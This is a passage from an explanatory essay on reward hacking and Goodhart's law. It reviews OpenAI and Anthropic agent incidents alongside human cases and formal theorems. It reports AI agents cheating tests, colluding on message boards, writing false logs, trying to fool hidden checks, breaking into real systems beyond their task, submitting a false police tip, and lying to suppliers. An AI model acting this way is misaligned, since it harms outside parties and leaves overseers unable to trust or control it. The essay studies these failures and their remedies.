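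Vaid's experiments used one kind of task, mostly one model, and usually a cheat that the experimenter had planted, so they don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use. They do help explain why one agent stopped, with a sound objection, and then mistook a "GO" from an unfamiliar agent for permission to continue. They also suggest that erasing a record of cheating may do more good than marking it as wrong. OpenAI accidentally erased the first message board, but the agents built another within days. Deleting the messages could not change what the model had learned in training or make the tasks solvable.

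### Anthropic's diagnosis of recklessness

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real companies' systems during security tests, and it later found a fourth. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up had left the connection open. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic said it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

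Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence. This kind of harm therefore does not require message boards. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

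In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the transcript with different evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it might cause harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unmistakable, when it stopped.

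Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped on its own when it realised it was on the real internet, but it usually carried on when Anthropic repeated the run.

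In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to the reasons OpenAI's agents gave, which nobody has tested in the same way. One of Anthropic's new monitors also wrongly accepted Mythos 5's explanations that the systems were simulated, and did not raise an alarm.

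Two further reports followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server, or got round restrictions such as a fee for data. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

One of these cases took little persistence or skill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved killing, it submitted an invented witness report. Its instructions banned logging in, giving personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. No list of forbidden actions can cover everything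 a sensible person would avoid. The police marked the report as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) returns to a more serious case. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 on a security exercise with internet access deliberately enabled, which was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic could not attribute this behaviour to a false statement about internet access.

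### What the companies changed

Both companies isolated their tests more strictly and added monitoring that can interrupt a run. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. In October it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

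Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they run it, and to state what is out of bounds. It wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the set-up, such as "You do not have internet access". If such a claim turns out to be false, as it did in the four incidents, the model has to decide for itself whether to go on, whereas an instruction still applies even if the connection is open.

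The companies are also trying to remove the reasons for cheating. In April, before it knew of any of the incidents, Anthropic stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, including some that were broken or open to cheating. It admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic checks. A reward it had designed to encourage honesty also went wrong, teaching a model to add too many disclaimers.

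OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent did a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is promising because GPT-5 cheated much less in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues when it could ask for human help. But Vaid's agents could also stop, and most of them still cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

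The reward for stopping is hard to set. Suppose success scores 1 and failure 0, and an agent has a 10% chance of solving a hard task honestly and a 5% chance of getting away with a cheat. A reward of 0.07 for stopping would make stopping better than cheating, but still worse than an honest attempt. If the cheat works 30% of the time, no fixed reward can do both, because any reward above 0.3 also makes giving up better than an honest attempt. A grader can avoid this by rewarding an agent for stopping only when the task is broken, but ExploitGym's creators had not always been able to tell which of their tasks were broken.

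The first results are mixed. In the test OpenAI designed after the attack, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

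## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases range from a fixed rule that failed within minutes to a sales system that did harm for more than a decade. The first table shows what each principal wanted, the measure used in its place, and who or what pushed that measure up.

| Case | Intended goal | Measure | Optimiser and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Lasting customer relationships | Products sold | Roughly 100,000 employees, judging by the dismissal rate |
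| Emergency departments | Prompt, good care | Share of patients leaving within four hours | Staff of 155 hospital trusts |
| Flash crash | A quick sale at a decent price | Trading volume | One program |
| Facebook's feed | Valuable contact between people | Weighted reactions, comments and reshares | One ranking system, plus everyone who wrote posts to suit it |
| ChatGPT | Honest, helpful answers | A mix of scores, including users' thumbs ratings | Training of one model with 500 million weekly users |
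| Coding agents | Software that works | Automated tests | Single agents in many separate runs |
| Vending machines | An honest, profitable business | Final bank balance | One agent per business |
| Hugging Face attack | A true picture of a model's hacking skill | A secret string | About 1,200 agents on message boards |

The second table compares how quickly things went wrong and what put them right.

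| Case | From target to gaming or failure | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Unknown | Investigators counted cases in 2000, and the board heard in 2014 | Abolishing the sales goals |
| Emergency departments | Unknown | Researchers described it in 2006 | None complete, and the target stayed |
| Flash crash | About nine minutes | At once, though the official explanation took almost five months | A five-second halt |
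| Facebook's feed | Months | Users complained within months, and the public learned of the internal findings in 2021 | Lower weights, with mixed results |
| ChatGPT | During training | Three days after the release began | Restoring the old version |
| Coding agents | Within one task | When someone reads the record, if anyone does | Protected tests and a way to ask for help, in part |
| Vending machines | Within one simulated year | When Andon Labs read the records | None that works for every model |
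| Hugging Face attack | About four hours | Staff saw signs in late May and made the connection in July | Isolation and monitoring, with training changes still unproven |

The times are only roughly comparable because AI agents leave detailed records, whereas nobody knows when a Wells Fargo banker first opened a fake account. Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often measures work.

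In all eight cases, the measure left out something the principal took for granted, such as the customer's consent or willing buyers. In several, people close to the work noticed the problem well before anyone changed the measure. Wells Fargo's investigators, Facebook's data scientists and OpenAI's expert testers raised concerns while the main figures still looked good.

Deceit, net harm and misunderstanding are each absent from at least one of the cases. The selling program of 2010 understood nothing and was incapable of deceit. The four-hour target appears to have saved lives, and many coding agents could explain exactly what the user wanted.

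### Five ways in which AI could widen the gap

Capable AI could widen the gap in several ways, and the cases support some of these better than others. AI systems may search more widely and act faster than people, run in many copies and learn one another's tricks. They may also lack the conscience, legal liability and reputation that restrain people.

A wider search finds more ways to raise a measure, including bad ones. The agents at Hugging Face are the clearest example, because they kept trying new routes until one worked. But a better search also finds more solutions that are honest. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the vending test without lying, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved about as many of Thaman's tasks as o3 with far less cheating. The flash crash differs from these cases because it involved no search.

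Speed leaves people less time to respond, but it does not explain why organisations waste the time they have. In 2010 anyone watching the market had only minutes to respond. According to Wijk and colleagues, within four hours OpenAI's agents had a cheat that worked on every task. Yet OpenAI had weeks of warning, and Wells Fargo took 12 years to act on its investigators' 2004 report.

When many copies of an agent are running, rare failures happen regularly. An agent that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million tasks. But a developer can repair every copy at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, whereas Wells Fargo had to change the habits of a whole workforce. A single agent can also cause serious harm. Claude Mythos 5 was working alone when it reached a security company's database.

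The best evidence on how cheating spreads comes from Vaid's experiments. With several models, seeing one accepted cheat led most agents to cheat. People copy each other too, as Wells Fargo's regional leaders did when they studied Arizona's sales methods, but agents can do it within hours and pass on working code. Cheating doesn't always spread, though, as Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in those tests.

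The evidence on human restraints, such as conscience, reputation and the law, is the most mixed. People almost never cheated on METR's tasks, but thousands of Wells Fargo's bankers cheated despite having the same restraints. Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected price fixing in a simulation where nobody would have punished it. Human restraints can fail under pressure, and training can give a model tendencies that serve a similar purpose.

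### Incomplete contracts and the vase

Economists and legal scholars have long studied how such restraints make delegation possible. No contract covers every situation. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People rely on courts, customs and each other's good sense to fill these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system's reward is incomplete for much the same reasons. Its designers can't foresee everything, need time and effort to write down what they do foresee, and have to leave out what they don't know how to reward.

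Their main example is a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract does not mention vases. A worker who broke it might have to pay for the damage, lose the job, get a bad reputation or simply feel guilty, so avoiding the vase is in effect an unwritten term of the contract. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no reason to avoid the vase.

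A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it is impossible to program in all of a community's norms this way. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, breaking the vase may be the right choice, unless the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather build systems that can consult the norms around them, as the worker does.

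In 2018, a model that could work out the missing term was a distant prospect, but current models often can. Claude Opus 5 recognised that price fixing might be illegal, and some of the agents at Hugging Face recognised that their attack was outside their task, but they did not give these unwritten terms enough weight. Courts and employers help make people take such terms seriously, but for a model this has to come from training or from controls on what it can do.

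Another solution from economics is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of every decision. An AI shopkeeper scored on its bank balance is in roughly this position, except that its ownership ends after a year and its customers cannot sue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that "selling" Facebook to its feed algorithms would mean including everything that users, advertisers and the company value in the algorithms' reward, which is the original problem.

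### A theorem about objectives that leave something out

The contract analogy explains why gaps exist but not how much damage they can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions the damage has no limit. The model has four main assumptions.

- A person values L features of the world, and more of any feature is better.
- The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
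- The agent's measure rises with each feature it includes, but it includes fewer than L.
- The agent changes the world step by step and eventually pushes the measure as high as it can go.

U is the value to the person. The theorem requires that, for every number u, the possible states of the world where U is at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, the agent eventually drives U down to u or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary, because without it some incomplete measure can keep rising while U repeatedly returns to an acceptable level.

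In an invented example, a software company can spend 10 units of money on features and security. For either good, each unit up to a level of 5 is worth 3, and each further unit is worth 1. Security can fall below zero if the company sells its customers' data to pay for more features. The agent's measure counts only features.

| Features (the measure) | Security | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
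| 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | −5 | 10 |
| 20 | −10 | 0 |
| 30 | −20 | −20 |

The value rises at first and then falls without limit, while the measure improves at every step. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they optimised chatbots against reward models. But the outcome depends on how far security can fall. If a rule kept security at 3 or more, the agent would finish with 7 features and 3 units of security, for a value of 26, which is higher than at the start.

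An incomplete measure does not necessarily do harm. The four-hour target left out nearly everything about the quality of care, but patients who left sooner had often been treated sooner, so meeting the target did not come entirely at the expense of the rest of their care. Hospital staff also never pushed the target to its limit, because they cared about other things and had limited means to do so.

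Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is an agent that leaves everything the measure omits unchanged, so that any gain in a well-chosen measure is a real gain. This is hard to build when nobody has a full list of what the measure omits. The second is to keep revising the measure. With 2 features and 8 units of security, the next feature is worth 3 and the last unit of security only 1, so it makes sense for the company to count features. At 5 features and 5 units of security, it should stop or change the measure.

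Revising the agent's objective works only if the agent does not waste resources, lets people make the changes, and does not change the world faster than they can react. Speed is therefore a source of harm in the theory as well. If the agent might destroy any amount of one good for a tiny gain in another, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

### Arguments that strong optimisation must do harm

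Several recent papers claim that harm is inevitable or nearly so, but they don't all mean the same thing by harm. An agent can fall short of the best possible result and still be very useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a yardstick that makes the difference explicit. Their baseline value, V₀, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Their orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

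V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In their simple grid world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. A result of 7.7 would be worse than having no agent, but hardly a catastrophe.

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a measure unhackable if raising it can never set back the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorems. If an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, the only unhackable measures are those that rank behaviour exactly as the goal does and trivial ones that rank all behaviour equally. If it has a finite list of options, other unhackable measures exist under a mild condition. So most measures leave some way to raise the score while setting back the goal, but the theorems don't establish that an agent will find it or how much harm it would do.

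Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI. They prove that an agent with limited effort puts too little into qualities that its evaluation omits, as long as the evaluation has some influence on its behaviour. They also argue that tools make the problem worse, because testers have to check how tools work together. With T tools, there are at least

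T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities to check, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If half of all pairs interact and testers can check two qualities per tool, they can cover all 10 qualities for 5 tools, but only 40 of 115 for 20 tools and 200 of 2,575 for 100.

This proof compares the agent with a perfect one, so the agent could still be much better than having no agent. It also counts every quality equally, although many may hardly matter. The proof's weakest step is its treatment of overall scores. Wang and Huang say that a single score for the whole job controls only one dimension of quality, but in their own model the true value is also a single number. A score that weighed everything correctly would cause no distortion, though nobody knows how to build one. They also conjecture that agents above some level of capability will begin to degrade the evaluation itself. The false log entries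 in the Hugging Face incident fit this conjecture, but they are only one case.

Small errors in a measure can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, describes an agent that should use an intermediate step to reach a goal. Suppose the agent earns 100 points each time it reaches the goal but needs about 50 moves to reach it again, so it averages about 2 points a move. If the designer also gives 5 points for each move spent at the intermediate step, the agent earns the most by staying there forever. The paper proves that this can happen in one constructed setting, not that it is common.

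The most alarming theorem is in an earlier paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). It concerns objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. To make such an objective safe for an extremely capable agent, the designer must supply at least D/p bits of information about what people want. p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is a KL divergence that compares the value required for safety with what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

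If safety requires a value of 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes and feasible. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far greater. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. How alarming the theorem is depends on these guesses, which nobody has tested.

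The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes, that the agent maximises it with full knowledge of its environment, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because anyone who knows that a blackout is bad in one town can infer that it is bad in the next. A second version of the theorem allows such inferences within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than the starting point. They leave open whether the theorem applies to models that stop learning before release, as most current models do.

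*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) relies less on a single theorem. It points out that training never fully achieves its objective and that the objective never fully captures the developer's intention. The resulting errors can grow in any direction the objective ignores, so Maier and colleagues expect them to be heavy-tailed. They call serious harm from continued optimisation a "plausible default" and want a firm limit on optimisation, since nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins.

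The argument that the alignment gap could lead to loss of human control also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals all give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Its proponents acknowledge that critics dispute how inevitable this is.

Not knowing how the errors are distributed is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are heavy-tailed. The scores that Kwa and colleagues examined were mostly not heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi add that in their normally distributed case, the measure loses its correlation with the goal among the very highest scores, even though the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being informative without becoming harmful.

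### The dispute over the diagnosis

The Hugging Face attack made these theoretical differences a subject of public argument. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) blames training that relentlessly optimises models for imperfect measures, such as user approval and test scores. He quotes an agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He suspects that training one large model for task after task distorts its general behaviour, but admits that nobody can be sure. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined fields such as legal work.

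His strongest evidence comes from the companies, since OpenAI's review of its training records and Anthropic's experiment with exploitable tasks both linked faulty rewards to break-ins. But simplicity and resistance to gaming often conflict. A secret string, a bank balance and a count of new accounts are very simple measures that failed because they left so much out. Narrow systems can also behave badly, as the program behind the flash crash did when it only sold futures. Narrower models could still limit the damage by having less knowledge and fewer tools to misuse.

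OpenAI puts more emphasis on safeguards that had not kept up with capabilities. Its strongest evidence is the later test showing that the usual instructions and control software could make break-ins far rarer without retraining. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The two diagnoses are compatible, because faulty rewards help to explain why the agents tried to get around the test, and weak safeguards explain why they succeeded.

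Calling the agents "rogue" is also open to objection, because they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, with a scorer that OpenAI had built, and staff who discovered the message board let the test continue. The word can make a management failure sound like a rebellion. But it isn't entirely wrong, because some agents abandoned their own tasks to help the group without being asked.

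The case for optimism is that capable models understand intentions better than any earlier system. Claude Opus 5.5 acted on that understanding when it reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. Capable models can also help people check work. The AI reviewer in the same experiments caught nearly every cheat, and Wijk and colleagues relied on a model for much of their reading.

Neither ability is enough by itself. OpenAI's o3 planned a cheat that it could identify as contrary to the user's intention, and Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in the vending test despite its good record in Vaid's test. A model that checks work can also make mistakes, as Anthropic's monitor did when it believed Mythos 5. Better understanding removes misread instructions as a cause of the gap, but the model may still not act on what it understands.

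### Remedies across the cases

Weaker incentives help most when the measure is badly distorted. In the model of Wells Fargo's incentives, a small bonus was worth more to the bank than a large one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but not for cooperating with other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed less strongly than the designer could. In AI training, stopping early or penalising drift has a similar effect. But weakening an incentive also means losing some good results, as Safelite would have if it had kept paying its fitters by the hour.

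Using several measures helps if their errors differ. If four reward models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a related method by Ramé and colleagues, who averaged the internal settings of several reward models and reduced reward hacking. Averaging does not remove an error that all the measures share, such as overrating flattery. ChatGPT's reward already combined several signals when it went wrong, and Wells Fargo's bankers learned to satisfy both the funding rate and the sales count.

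Hidden checks have a mixed record. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. OpenAI's agents suspected a second check and spent days trying to fool it. It may be better to examine how the agent did the work. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes scoring only the finished product from scoring the whole record of a run. Scoring the whole record makes it possible to penalise an agent for how it got its result. Shopify's head of engineering did something similar by looking at what the biggest token users were doing. However, METR warns that training a model against such scrutiny can teach it to hide its cheating.

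A pause works if something useful happens during it. In 2010 a five-second pause gave buyers enough time to return to the market. The interruption to the message board at OpenAI achieved little because the agents still had the same tasks and training. A pause in AI development would likewise need to give people time to change the tasks, the safeguards or the model.

In several cases, people or AI agents had no accepted way to report failure. Wells Fargo's bankers could not safely say that a target was out of reach, and OpenAI's agents scored zero for correctly reporting that a task was impossible. Letting GPT-5 ask for human help greatly reduced its cheating on impossible tasks, but most of Vaid's agents copied cheats that had been accepted, even though they could stop instead. Reporting failure has to earn credit, and even then people and agents may choose something else that the system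 visibly accepts.

Dropping the target is the most thorough remedy and the hardest to apply generally. Meta and Amazon could close their leaderboards and lose little, because token counts were never what they wanted, and Wells Fargo could sell accounts without sales goals. But abolishing the four-hour limit in 2011 would probably have led to more deaths. Developers who use reinforcement learning need some reward, so they can't drop measurement altogether, but they can drop individual tasks that reward the wrong behaviour.
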